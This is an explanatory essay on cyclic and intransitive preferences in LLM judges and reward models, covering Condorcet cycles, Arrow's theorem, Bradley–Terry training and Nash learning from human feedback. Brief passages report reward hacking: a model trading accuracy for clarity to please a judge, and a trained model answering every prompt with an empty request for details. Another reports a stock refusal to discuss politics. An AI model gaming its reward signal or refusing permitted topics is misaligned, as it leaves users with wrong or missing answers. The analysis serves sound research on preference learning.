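If shorter times and answers are better, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. A majority of the criteria therefore favors GPT-3.5 over GPT-4, but few people choosing a model would give up 25 percentage points of accuracy to save 0.08 seconds and a fraction of a byte.

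Gordienko and colleagues found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But they searched many combinations of models and measures, and 23 models form 1,771 triples, so this figure doesn't show that a typical triple is cyclic. Counting can't produce a cycle among three models if one of them never comes last. In the table, each model comes last on one measure. The researchers tested a more general version of this condition, called single-peakedness, which held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of model sets and measures they tried.

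Averaging each model's ranks across the measures avoids cycles, but adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. On world history, Claude 3 Opus was third by average rank, ahead of GPT-3.5. The researchers then added Llama 2, which was the least accurate model in the comparison but faster than Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed. The researchers found similar reversals in 44 subjects.

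In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) produced cycles by letting the criterion vary from pair to pair. They used HelpSteer, a dataset of responses scored separately for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each of 7,497 prompts, they took four responses and compared every pair on one attribute, drawn at random for that pair. The difference in scores on that attribute determined the probability of preferring one response to the other. Although the scores never changed, 118 of the resulting sets of preferences, or 1.6 percent, were cyclic. Another 4,924 satisfied strong stochastic transitivity.

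Cycles were probably rare because a response that scores well on one attribute often scores well on others. The patient's drafts have no such overlap. A judge that picked one of the three criteria at random for each pair and chose the draft that scored higher on that criterion would produce a cycle a third of the time.

Chen and colleagues used these preferences to simulate repeated training, in which each version of a model helps generate the comparisons for the next. When preferences were cyclic and training relied heavily on the latest version, the model could keep shifting between responses indefinitely.

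The researchers added the random draw themselves, so the resulting cycles don't show that human raters or LLM judges switch criteria in this way. Switching between criteria also can't easily explain all the cycles in LLM judges, because Gupta and Kumar's judges produced cycles even when they compared summaries on a single criterion. However, a criterion such as coherence may itself have several parts.

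### May the weights change from pair to pair?

Suppose the judge gives each criterion a weight, with the three weights adding up to one, and prefers the draft with the higher weighted total. For the patient's drafts (with A's accuracy back at 3), the results are simple:

- A beats B if clarity has less than a third of the weight.
- B beats C if safety advice has less than a third.
- C beats A if accuracy has less than a third.

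Each verdict is reasonable on its own. Together they would require three weights that are all below one third but add up to one, which is impossible. A judge that bases all three verdicts on weighted totals must have changed the weights between verdicts.

Nurmi argues in *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption* that a person's grounds for preferring A to B may differ from their grounds for preferring B to C, so nothing guarantees that they will prefer A to C, and rationality doesn't require it. His example compares three universities on publications, teaching and external impact. The resulting preferences form a cycle when each criterion counts equally and the majority of criteria decides each comparison.

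Nurmi is right that different considerations can decide different comparisons, but this also happens under a fixed rule. Suppose a developer thinks that leaving out the warning signs is serious, while the gap between a brief mention and a careful list is minor. She might give 0 points for safety advice to B, 4 to A and 4.5 to C. Safety advice then matters a lot between A and B and very little between A and C, but the totals of 8 for A, 7.5 for C and 5 for B still rank the drafts. There is no cycle because each draft's points don't depend on the draft it is compared with. To defend the original cycle, Nurmi would need the stronger claim that the other draft in a comparison can change how much accuracy a given amount of safety advice is worth. Temkin's Essentially Comparative View would allow that, but people's use of several criteria doesn't establish it.

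Tversky's own defence was more practical. He doubted that his students were irrational, because comparing complicated options is hard and a shortcut may give good results most of the time. Bar-Hillel and Margalit compare such shortcuts to rounding in arithmetic. An accountant who rounds every figure may publish a table in which 1 and 1 add up to 3, because the real figures were 1.4 and 1.4. Rounding is sensible, but anyone who needs an exact total must go back to the original figures. Similarly, a cycle can come from a sensible shortcut and still be a reason to compare those drafts more carefully.

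Tversky noted that people who use shortcuts assume the world isn't designed to take advantage of them. He describes a car buyer who starts with a basic model at $2,089 and adds accessories one by one, each seeming worth its small price. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car, then realises he would rather have the basic one. Training a language model on a judge's verdicts could exploit a shortcut in a similar way, since training favours whatever the judge rewards. If the judge ignores small losses of accuracy, the model could repeatedly give up a little accuracy for clarity until its answers are clear but wrong. So the defence is weaker for a judge that supplies a training signal than for one that occasionally picks a draft.

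In Bar-Hillel and Margalit's most convincing examples of reasonable cycles, the value of an option depends on the alternative. Somebody betting on two-runner races may rightly back A against B, B against C, and C against A. Each bet pays if the chosen runner beats that opponent, so a cycle in the odds justifies a cycle in the choices. The patient reads only one draft, so its value to her doesn't depend on the alternative.

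### When neither draft is better

A fixed trade-off rule assumes that there is some rate at which clarity makes up for lost accuracy. Some philosophers think that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The standard argument for this is the small-improvement argument. Applied to drafts A and C, it goes as follows:

1. After careful thought, neither A nor C seems better than the other.
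2. Add one useful sentence about the pharmacology to A, and call the result A+. A+ is better than A.
3. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would be better than C, so A+ would be better than C.
4. But A+ doesn't seem better than C. One extra sentence doesn't settle how to weigh pharmacology against a list of symptoms.
5. So A and C aren't equally good. If neither is better, they are incomparable.

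The obvious objection is that "neither seems better" may only reflect ignorance. If two suitcases feel equally heavy, adding a sock to one won't make it feel heavier, but one of them is still heavier. Likewise, one draft may be better even if nobody can tell which. Defenders of incomparability reply that the doubt can remain even when we know everything about the two options, because there is no common scale for pharmacology and symptoms. Others, such as Broome, attribute these cases to vagueness in the word "better". The argument shows that difficulty in choosing isn't a sign of equality, but it doesn't settle which of these explanations is right.

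A developer can run the same test on a judge, but the result is ambiguous. If the judge nearly always picks A+ over A, yet picks each of them over C only about half the time, it may be treating A and C as incomparable. Alternatively, nearly identical texts may be easier for it to compare, as with the shortened copy of draft A in the discussion of random error.

If drafts can be incomparable, like Broome's cathedral and stone circle, some verdicts may arise only because the judge was forced to choose. A judge that settles such cases by counting the criteria each draft wins on will produce the patient's cycle every time. The fault lies in the question, which excluded the correct answer that the drafts are incomparable.

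The experiments described above all forced a choice between the options. Tversky didn't let his students express indifference. When Song and colleagues let a Llama 3 base model write freely, it produced a list that included "I choose Gamble 1", "I choose Gamble 2" and "I can't choose". They treated this as a hallucination and restricted the models to a single token naming a gamble. The base model was probably just continuing a pattern, not deliberately refusing to choose, but the restriction would have prevented a deliberate refusal too.

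A judge that can declare ties also needs a separate answer for "no ranking". A tie means that the drafts are equally good, and judgements of equality have to be transitive too. If the judge declares A and C equal and A+ better than A, it must also prefer A+ to C. If it leaves A and C unranked, it can also leave A+ and C unranked without inconsistency. Without a separate answer for "no ranking", a developer will count a refusal to rank as a tie and may report a false inconsistency.

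Nurmi gives an example in which declining to rank seems reasonable. Three advisers compare two applicants for a professorship on research, teaching and fundraising.

| Adviser | Research | Teaching | Fundraising | Adviser's majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B | A |
| 3 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority on each criterion | A | B | B | |

Two of the three advisers favour A overall, but B wins on two of the three criteria. Nurmi concludes that whoever makes the appointment has no complete preference between the applicants. The same conflict can arise when a panel of LLM judges applies a list of criteria. A developer could avoid it by deciding in advance to combine the criteria first, but would need to justify that order.

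One way to satisfy transitivity when several criteria matter is to declare a trade-off rule that combines each draft's scores into a single total without reference to its rival. Transitivity doesn't determine the weights. With weights of 0.5 on accuracy, 0.3 on safety advice and 0.2 on clarity, the order is A, B, C. Swapping the weights on accuracy and safety advice changes the order to C, A, B. Both rules are consistent, so whoever chooses between them has to judge what patients need and defend that judgement.

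The other way is to let the judge withhold a ranking. The most cautious version ranks one draft above another only if the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This ranking can't form a cycle. It leaves A, B and C unranked but still puts A above A−, the version without the warning signs, so A− could never be chosen while A was available. With many criteria, however, few drafts match or beat another on every one, so the judge will often have no ranking to report.

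A developer can rank more pairs by committing to a range of weights instead of exact ones, and accepting a ranking only if it holds throughout the range. If she is sure only that clarity deserves less than a third of the weight, she can rank A above B and leave the other two pairs unranked. Economists have also tried to recover a ranking from preferences that are already intransitive. Nishimura (2013) proposes a rule, called the transitive core, for inferring from such preferences which options make a person better off.

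The chatbot must still send the patient something. It can send any draft that no other draft beats, which need not mean that draft is better than the rest. The developer should record this as a choice among unranked drafts, because if the training data lists it as a preference, the next judge would learn a ranking that the current judge never made.

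## Cycles made by pooling many raters

Suppose a pharmacist, a layperson and a nurse each rank the three drafts on ibuprofen. The pharmacist cares only about accuracy and ranks them A, B, C. The layperson cares only about clarity and ranks them B, C, A. The nurse cares only about safety advice and ranks them C, A, B. These are the same orders the three criteria produced before, but each is now a different person's ranking, and nobody has to weigh one criterion against another.

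| Comparison | Pharmacist | Layperson | Nurse | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | C | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

Each person has a consistent ranking, yet the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, which *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces to the Marquis de Condorcet's work of 1785. Even a thousand pharmacists, a thousand laypeople and a thousand nurses with these rankings would produce the same cycle, with the same two-thirds majorities. An evaluator that learned to predict the majority's choice in each pair would reproduce it.

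### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a better voting rule could turn any set of rankings into a group ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do this while meeting some modest conditions. Suppose there are at least three options, and the rule has to produce a complete and transitive group ranking whatever rankings the individuals hold. Arrow's theorem is that the rule must then break at least one of these conditions:

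- **Unanimity:** if everybody prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- **Independence:** the group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y, and not on where anybody puts a third option.
- **No dictator:** there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions, but it doesn't always produce a ranking. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) describes Arrow's theorem as a formal generalisation of Condorcet's paradox, because any rule that meets these conditions will produce a cycle for some combination of individual rankings. A developer who wants one ranking from many raters therefore has to give up at least one condition. Scalar reward models generally violate independence, usually without anyone having chosen this.

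### The two-thirds bound

Pooling of this kind limits how strong a cycle can be. Suppose an evaluator answers each comparison by drawing one rater at random and giving that rater's preference. P(A,B) is then the share of raters who rank A above B. If every rater has a fixed ranking, the limit follows in three steps:

1. No ranking can put A over B, B over C and C over A. Each rater therefore agrees with at most two of the three.
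2. Averaging over the raters, P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) is at most 2.
3. Three numbers that each exceed two thirds add up to more than 2, so the three probabilities can't all exceed two thirds.

The pharmacist, layperson and nurse reach this limit. A rater who ranks the drafts ABC, BCA or CAB agrees with two of the cycle's three steps, and a rater with any other ranking agrees with one. If q is the share of raters who hold one of those three rankings, the sum is 1 + q. A majority cycle requires a sum above 1.5, so more than half the raters must hold one of those rankings.

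If a judge follows each step of a three-way cycle with probability 0.95, the three probabilities sum to 2.85. Drawing at random from fixed rankings can't produce a sum above 2, so the judge can't be choosing that way, whether the rankings belong to different people or are orderings inside a single model. The simplest General Preference Model, with its three arrows a third of a turn apart, gives each step a probability of about 0.70, for a sum of 2.11. It can therefore represent choice probabilities that no population of consistent raters could produce through random draws.

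Careless raters don't explain a sum above 2. If each rater reverses a verdict at random with probability e, all three probabilities move towards one half, and the largest possible sum falls to 2 − e. But sampling error can explain a small excess. With 100 comparisons per pair, the observed sum has a standard error of about 0.08, so 2.1 is weak evidence and 2.2 is fairly strong. The test also weakens as cycles get longer. A ranking can agree with three steps of a four-step cycle, so all four probabilities can reach 75 percent.

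The bound fails if different people judge different pairs. Suppose a developer sends A and B to pharmacists, who all choose A; B and C to laypeople, who all choose B; and C and A to nurses, who all choose C. The sum is then 3, although every rater has a consistent ranking. Assigning raters to pairs at random prevents this.

It also fails if the evaluator gives the majority's choice instead of one rater's. With the original three raters, the majority always picks A over B, B over C and C over A, so the sum is again 3. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers replace the votes on each pair with a single majority label and discard the split as noise. An LLM judge at temperature zero does something similar by always outputting its more probable answer.

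A sum above 2 rules out only one form of pooling, and a sum below 2 rules out almost nothing. Given any three probabilities that sum to between 1 and 2, some population of consistent raters could produce them. But a single incoherent judge that prefers each answer to the next one in the cycle with probability 0.6 would also produce a sum in that range, 1.8.

If the raters are still available, a more direct test is to have each of them compare all three pairs. If nearly every rater's answers form a ranking but the majorities still form a cycle, pooling is the cause. Most preference data can't support this test because few raters see enough pairs. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions about the population, just two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater it contains and in what proportions, but one is not.

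### What training does with the votes

A pairwise preference model trained on the three raters' votes learns a probability near two thirds for each majority preference, so it reproduces the cycle. A scalar reward model gives each draft a single score, so it can only rank the drafts or tie them.

Halpern and colleagues explain how Bradley–Terry training ranks answers. If there are unlimited data and each answer can have any score, training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average win rate against the other answers in the data equals its actual one. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by how often they win on average. This is the same ranking that the Borda count, a voting rule, would give.

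The Borda count can overrule a majority even when there is no cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five raters, applied here to the three drafts. Two raters rank them A, B, C, and three rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two. But A beats B by five votes to none, so A wins 70 percent of its votes on average, C wins 60 percent and B wins 20 percent. The reward model therefore puts A first. Without B in the data, it would have put C first. The order of A and C depends on whether B is included, which Arrow's independence condition forbids.

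This result may be reasonable, since A is everybody's first or second choice, while two of the five raters put C last. The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable, and its critics complain that it therefore favours bland ones. A developer might reasonably want either outcome, but should know which one the training method produces.

Dependence on other answers is harder to defend when those answers are near-copies. In the cycle with majorities of two thirds, the three drafts tie. If we add a paraphrase of B that raters find exactly as good as B, A faces two drafts that it usually beats instead of one, and it becomes the winner with an average win rate of 56 percent. Both versions of B stay at 50 percent, and C falls to 44 percent. Language models constantly generate paraphrases, so the outcome may depend on how many versions of the same answer the model happened to produce.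 Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

The choice of pairs matters too. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider the same cycle when one of the three comparisons is missing from the data:

| Missing comparison | Order of the fitted scores |
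|---|---|
| A and C | A, B, C |
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |

With majorities of two thirds, the fitted scores in the first row put A ahead of B by 0.69 and B ahead of C by the same amount. The reward model would therefore predict that 80 percent of raters prefer A to C, when only a third do. The person who selects the pairs can decide which draft wins, much like someone who sets the order of a knockout tournament, but a gap in the data can have the same effect without anyone intending it.

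Real reward models can also break unanimity, because they compute all scores from shared parameters instead of giving each answer its own free score. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem for models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For some sets of answers and raters, every rater prefers one answer to another, but the fitted model ranks them the other way round. This can happen because the weights that suit most of the comparisons can be wrong for that pair. The theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are.

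Reinforcement learning can then magnify a small lead until the chatbot gives almost everybody the same draft, even though the raters were nearly tied. In the standard formulation, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly the reward counts. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than each rival's and β is 50, A's odds against each rival grow by a factor of 148.

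### How common majority cycles are

Liu and colleagues prove that, if there are no ties, a scalar reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. To represent them, the model only has to score X above Y whenever most raters prefer X to Y, and the scores don't have to match the size of the majority. A reward model that fails even this test therefore gets the majority's choice wrong in at least one pair.

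They also argue that such cycles are almost inevitable. If at least three raters each rank n responses independently, and every ranking is equally likely, the probability of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially as n grows.

Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6 percent) produce a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate trios, and the chance that none of the ten is cyclic is (17/18)¹⁰, or 56 percent. With 300 responses, and so 100 separate trios, the chance is 0.3 percent. The chance of avoiding every cycle is lower than these figures, because overlapping trios can also be cyclic.

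Completely random rankings are unrealistic, so Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are better than others. Each response has a weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from those that remain, and so on. As long as the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

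But this result holds the number of raters fixed. Under the Luce model, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another follows the Bradley–Terry model, so each rater is more likely to prefer the response with the greater weight. For any fixed set of responses with unequal weights, a majority of a large enough crowd will almost certainly prefer the higher-weight response in every pair, which produces a ranking with no cycles. The cycles come from small panels that happened to disagree, so they are closer to random error than to the lasting division between pharmacists, laypeople and nurses.

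A cycle also matters less if some response beats everything in it, since a developer who needs one answer can use that response. Liu and colleagues show that the chance of having such a response falls towards zero as well, but slowly, as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves it.

Real rankings contain more agreement than these models assume. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined a large collection of rankings, including rankings of cities and results from Formula 1 and the Tour de France. In 86 percent of these "elections", one option beat every other. In another 8 percent, the best option tied with at least one rival but lost to none. In the remaining 6 percent, every option lost to some other. These elections must contain a cycle, because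 following the losses from one option to the next eventually leads back to an earlier option.

The rate varied widely between datasets. About 96 percent of elections with nearly identical rankings had an outright winner, compared with only 37 percent of those based on city rankings. By the same reasoning, 35 percent of the city elections contained a cycle. These cycle rates are minimums, since an election with a winner can also have a cycle among lower-ranked options. The results suggest that how much people agree matters more than Liu and colleagues' emphasis on near certainty implies, but they don't refute the theorem, which concerns very large numbers of options.

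Pásztor and colleagues report a much higher rate for answers from language models. With 20 answers to each prompt in a validation set, they found at least one cycle for 57 percent of the prompts. However, their five "annotators" were reward models rather than people. Each was trained to predict scores for one attribute (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity or verbosity), and they chose the right answer in only 59 to 78 percent of validation pairs. The researchers also counted simpler and shorter answers as better, which puts those two attributes in conflict with the other three. The 57 percent figure therefore reflects conflict between criteria, plus some prediction error.

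Even so, the five attributes' rankings agreed far more than random rankings would. Five random rankings of 20 answers produce about 79 cyclic trios on average, but 43 percent of the prompts had no cycles.

To measure how often the majority preferences of human raters form a cycle, developers would need several people to compare the same answers in every possible pair. They rarely collect such data. Xing found a cyclic component in votes from Chatbot Arena, but that doesn't establish how common majority cycles are. Nobody can yet say with confidence how many of an evaluator's cycles come from its raters.

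### Whether anybody is being irrational

In *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets* (1954), James Buchanan objected to Arrow's demand that group choices be rational. He argued that rationality is a property of individuals, and that demanding it of a group treats the group as a being with purposes of its own. He also thought that shifting majorities could be healthy because no minority has to lose permanently, whereas a stable group ranking might let one majority impose its will for good.

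Arrow defended transitivity in the second edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1963) without assuming that society has a mind. He was concerned that, without a group ranking, the outcome would depend on which options come up and in what order. A group might also remain stuck with an arrangement when it could have had a better one. On this defence, transitivity is a requirement on a good procedure, and a group can want it for practical reasons.

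Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups have to act as one agent. A court or a company makes commitments and gives reasons, and other people hold it to both. Such a group can contradict itself if it takes a majority vote on every question. Suppose a three-member hospital committee will release a draft if and only if it is both accurate and clear. One member thinks it is both, another thinks it is accurate but unclear, and the third thinks it is clear but inaccurate. Two members then think the draft is accurate and two think it is clear, but two oppose releasing it.

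*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* shows that this problem, known as the discursive dilemma, has the same form as Condorcet's. In both, people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and some combinations of answers are inadmissible. Each person gives an admissible combination, but taking the majority answer to each question produces an inadmissible one. List and Pettit conclude that a group that has to act as an agent must sometimes go against the majority on a question to keep its views coherent. The views of such a group don't simply reduce to those of its members.

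Buchanan's objection is convincing for the people who rate an AI system's answers. They are mostly strangers who have made no joint decision, so they aren't a group in List and Pettit's sense. The three raters of the drafts each have a ranking, and all three reports of what most of them prefer are true. The filters that delete cyclic verdicts as noise would delete accurate information about the raters' disagreement.

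His defence of shifting majorities is less helpful here. A voter who loses one election may win the next, but a chatbot trained on a fixed reward model sends the same draft to every patient until somebody retrains it. If A wins because of a gap in the data, the laypeople and nurses lose every time. Arrow's worry about the path applies directly to the developer, who chose the pairs, the raters and the training method.

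List and Pettit's argument applies only if the evaluator has to give a single, reasoned view of its own, rather than report what most raters prefer. But if a developer reads a cyclic report as an assessment of quality, and "better than" is transitive, at least one of the judgements in the cycle must be false, even if the report summarises the raters' preferences accurately.

### Methods that keep the cycle

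Some researchers train directly on pairwise preferences instead of forcing them into a ranking. The best-known method is Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind introduced. It treats training as a game between two language models. Each generates an answer to the same prompt, and the one whose answer raters would be more likely to prefer wins. Training looks for a strategy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

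maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′).

Here π and π′ are the two models' probabilities of giving each answer. If one answer beats all the others, the solution is to give that answer every time. Otherwise, if there are no ties, the solution is to choose at random among several answers. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery.

Suppose 40 percent of raters are pharmacists (A, B, C), 35 percent are laypeople (B, C, A) and 25 percent are nurses (C, A, B). Then 65 percent prefer A to B, 75 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer C to A. Pásztor and colleagues give formulas for the equilibrium in this type of case:

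- the probability of A is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5
- the probability of B is 1 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.2
- the probability of C is 1 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.3

Against an opponent that always gives B, this mixture wins with probability 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.5, counting a match between identical drafts as half a win. It also scores 0.5 against A and against C, so no opponent can score more than 0.5 against it. Each draft's share is proportional to how far the majority exceeds one half in the comparison between the other two. A gets the largest share because the majority for B over C is the largest.

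Other methods give different answers from the same votes. If the data include all three pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model puts B first because B has the highest average win rate (55 percent), even though B has the smallest share in the equilibrium. Pásztor and colleagues propose another game, in which a "leader" answers first and a "follower" sees that answer and tries to improve it. The leader does best with A, because only 60 percent of raters prefer the follower's reply over A, compared with 65 percent over B and 75 percent over C. The results differ because the methods use different rules to settle a disagreement that the votes leave open, and none of the results is a mistake about what the raters prefer.

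Nash learning restores some of what Buchanan liked about shifting majorities, because each group of raters gets its favourite some of the time. It also avoids the worst outcome of the knockout. If every rater prefers A to A−, which is A without the warning signs, and A− does no better than A against B and C, the equilibrium never includes A−.

Halpern and colleagues describe a result for raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how reliably they pick the answer that benefits them more. In the worst case, choosing the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry reward can reduce the average benefit by a factor of about η or more. For large η, Nash learning limits the loss to a factor of about η/2, and no rule that uses only one comparison per rater can guarantee a smaller loss.

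The drawback is that two patients who ask the same question may get different advice by chance. Such variation is harmless in a poem but awkward in advice about medication. A developer might instead ask the patient whether she wants a technical or a simple explanation, which could settle the disagreement in her case.

The leader and follower suit users who can ask for another draft. In the symmetric cycle, the follower responds to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A, so three attempts show the user every draft. Three independent draws from the Nash equilibrium include the user's favourite only 70 percent of the time.

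In Pásztor and colleagues' experiments with a small Qwen model, the version trained by Nash learning beat the version trained on ordinary rewards in 61 percent of comparisons. The reward-trained version gave a stock refusal to discuss politics. But the comparisons used the same five-attribute preference function that supplied the training signal, so the result shows mainly that Nash learning optimised this function better. A model could still exploit the function when the cycles were kept. With one setting, a larger model trained by the researchers' own method answered every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details.

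All these methods need an evaluator that can represent a cycle, such as a pairwise preference model or a General Preference Model. Huang and colleagues' hybrid model separates the cyclic part from the rest. It uses a theorem from game theory which shows that the scores between pairs of answers split in exactly one way into a difference of ordinary rewards and a cyclic remainder that averages to zero for each answer.

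In the 40, 35 and 25 percent population, the log odds are 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C, and 0.41 for C over A. Averaging each draft's log odds over all three drafts, with 0 for the comparison with itself, gives rewards of 0.07 for A, 0.16 for B and −0.23 for C. Subtracting the differences between these rewards from the log odds leaves a cyclic part of 0.71 at every step, which is larger than any difference between the rewards. A developer who saw only the ranking B, A, C would therefore miss most of what the raters expressed.

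Huang and colleagues also use the split to organise training, starting with the transitive part to establish a general standard of quality and gradually adding the cyclic part. The resulting model did better on two chatbot benchmarks than models trained by an earlier self-play method with either a Bradley–Terry model or a General Preference Model. Since that comparison changes both the evaluator and the training schedule, it doesn't isolate the benefit of representing cycles. The split also can't identify the source of a cycle, because an incoherent judge with the same choice probabilities would have the same cyclic part.

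### What an evaluator can tell apart

The differences between answers that an evaluator can detect also affect whether its preferences contain a cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models that turn each answer into a list of features and then compute a score from those features. It divides the model's error into two parts. Embedding loss comes from treating different answers as the same. Agreement cost arises because no scores can fit all the preferences among the answers the model does distinguish.

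Their main example can be applied to the patient's drafts. Suppose the drafts have only two relevant features. A and C mention the warning signs, and B and C are easy to read. Two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that detects only the warning signs has to score A and C equally, although most raters prefer C. A model that detects both features can distinguish all three drafts, but no scores can fit all three majority preferences, because they form a cycle.

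Dong and colleagues prove that, as features are added, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls or stays level while a lower bound on the agreement cost rises or stays level, provided each richer set of features preserves the distinctions made by the poorer ones. They conclude that the best representation may have an intermediate level of detail. In their experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings, human votes on chatbot answers and artificial data, the total error was often lowest at such a level.

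Dividing the error this way is useful, but the conclusion about the total needs qualifying. A model that detects both features can always ignore one of them, so with a perfect fit the extra feature can't increase the total error. In the example, both models do best by predicting an even split for every pair, with an error of 0.057 per comparison. The second feature only moves that error from embedding loss to agreement cost. Where the total rose in the experiments, the way the researchers fitted the rewards must be the cause, since cycles alone can't increase it.

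The trade-off is therefore mainly about what the developer can see. The model that detects only the warning signs appears to give a simple, consistent ranking of the drafts, without a cycle, because it ignores readability, the only thing the laypeople cared about.

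## Several orderings inside one model

A single language model might behave as though it contained the orderings of the pharmacist, the layperson and the nurse. Language models learn from text by millions of authors with conflicting values, and often from the verdicts of many annotators. Suppose the patient's judge draws one of the three orderings at random for each comparison. It could pick A over B by the pharmacist's ordering, B over C by the layperson's and C over A by the nurse's. The verdicts would then form a cycle, although none of the orderings contains one.

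Chawla, Thompson and Young propose this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, where they describe a language model as a "parliament of thoughts". They claim only that models choose as if they had several orderings, and leave open what happens inside the models. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on other models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* and found little support for it.

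### A test for a single scale

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. In two tasks, the models gave opinions on which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The people came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which members of the public judged such dilemmas. In the other two tasks, which had correct answers, the models chose which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task repeatedly, with four prompt wordings, both orders of presentation and random letters as labels.

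The researchers first asked whether a single scale could explain the choices. On this hypothesis, each item has a fixed score, every comparison adds independent random noise to both scores, and the item with the higher total wins. Choices of this kind satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. For three items X, Y and Z, in descending order of average win rate, the researchers therefore measured the shortfall

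max(P(X,Y), P(Y,Z)) − P(X,Z),

counting it as zero when negative. They compared the average shortfall with 1,000 simulations in which an item's chance of winning depended only on the gap between the two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was too large for nearly every model and task, and it remained too large when they tested each wording and order separately. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

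That example is a cycle, but the test also counts trios without one. This is because only the weak condition is transitivity of the preference itself, as *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out. The judge that found draft A easier to compare with its shortened copy than with draft B ranked the drafts consistently, but it would still show a shortfall of 0.39. Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices, but their test only rules out a single scale with independent noise.

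### The mixture model

They then fitted a mixture Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item several scores, one for each ordering:

P(X,Y) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + e^(−(sₖ(X) − sₖ(Y))))].

Here πₖ is how often the model uses ordering k, sₖ(X) is the score of X in that ordering, and αₖ is the share of choices the model makes by guessing. The researchers included αₖ because language models often decline to choose in hard ethical cases, or say they are picking at random.

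Suppose the patient's judge picks at random in 10 percent of comparisons. In the rest, it uses the pharmacist's, layperson's and nurse's orderings equally often, and the scores are far enough apart that it follows each ordering without error. Then P(A,B) is 0.05 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.65, and P(B,C) and P(C,A) are also 0.65.

The fit allowed up to five orderings and favoured using few. The reported "effective" number of orderings accounts for how common each one is. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90 to 10 split counts as about 1.4.

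| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

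An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly. The two values closest to 5 may reflect the limit of five more than the models.

The fit gave more than one ordering in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It gave essentially one in the other nine, although the earlier test had rejected a single scale in all of them. One of the nine was OLMo's choices between half-lives, which had one of the largest shortfalls of all. Several orderings can't explain why strong stochastic transitivity failed there, but differences in how hard the pairs are to compare might.

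The best evidence for the mixture comes from prediction. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted the mixture to the rest, and predicted the hidden choices. The mixture matched or beat a single Bradley–Terry scale in most cases, even when the single scale also allowed for guessing. Its predictions improved most on the Moral Machine and half-lives, and little or not at all on populations and jokes. The researchers attribute the small gains to fits that were close to a single ordering on those two tasks. But their table shows several orderings for four of the seven models on populations and for five on jokes, so in those cases the extra orderings evidently added little.

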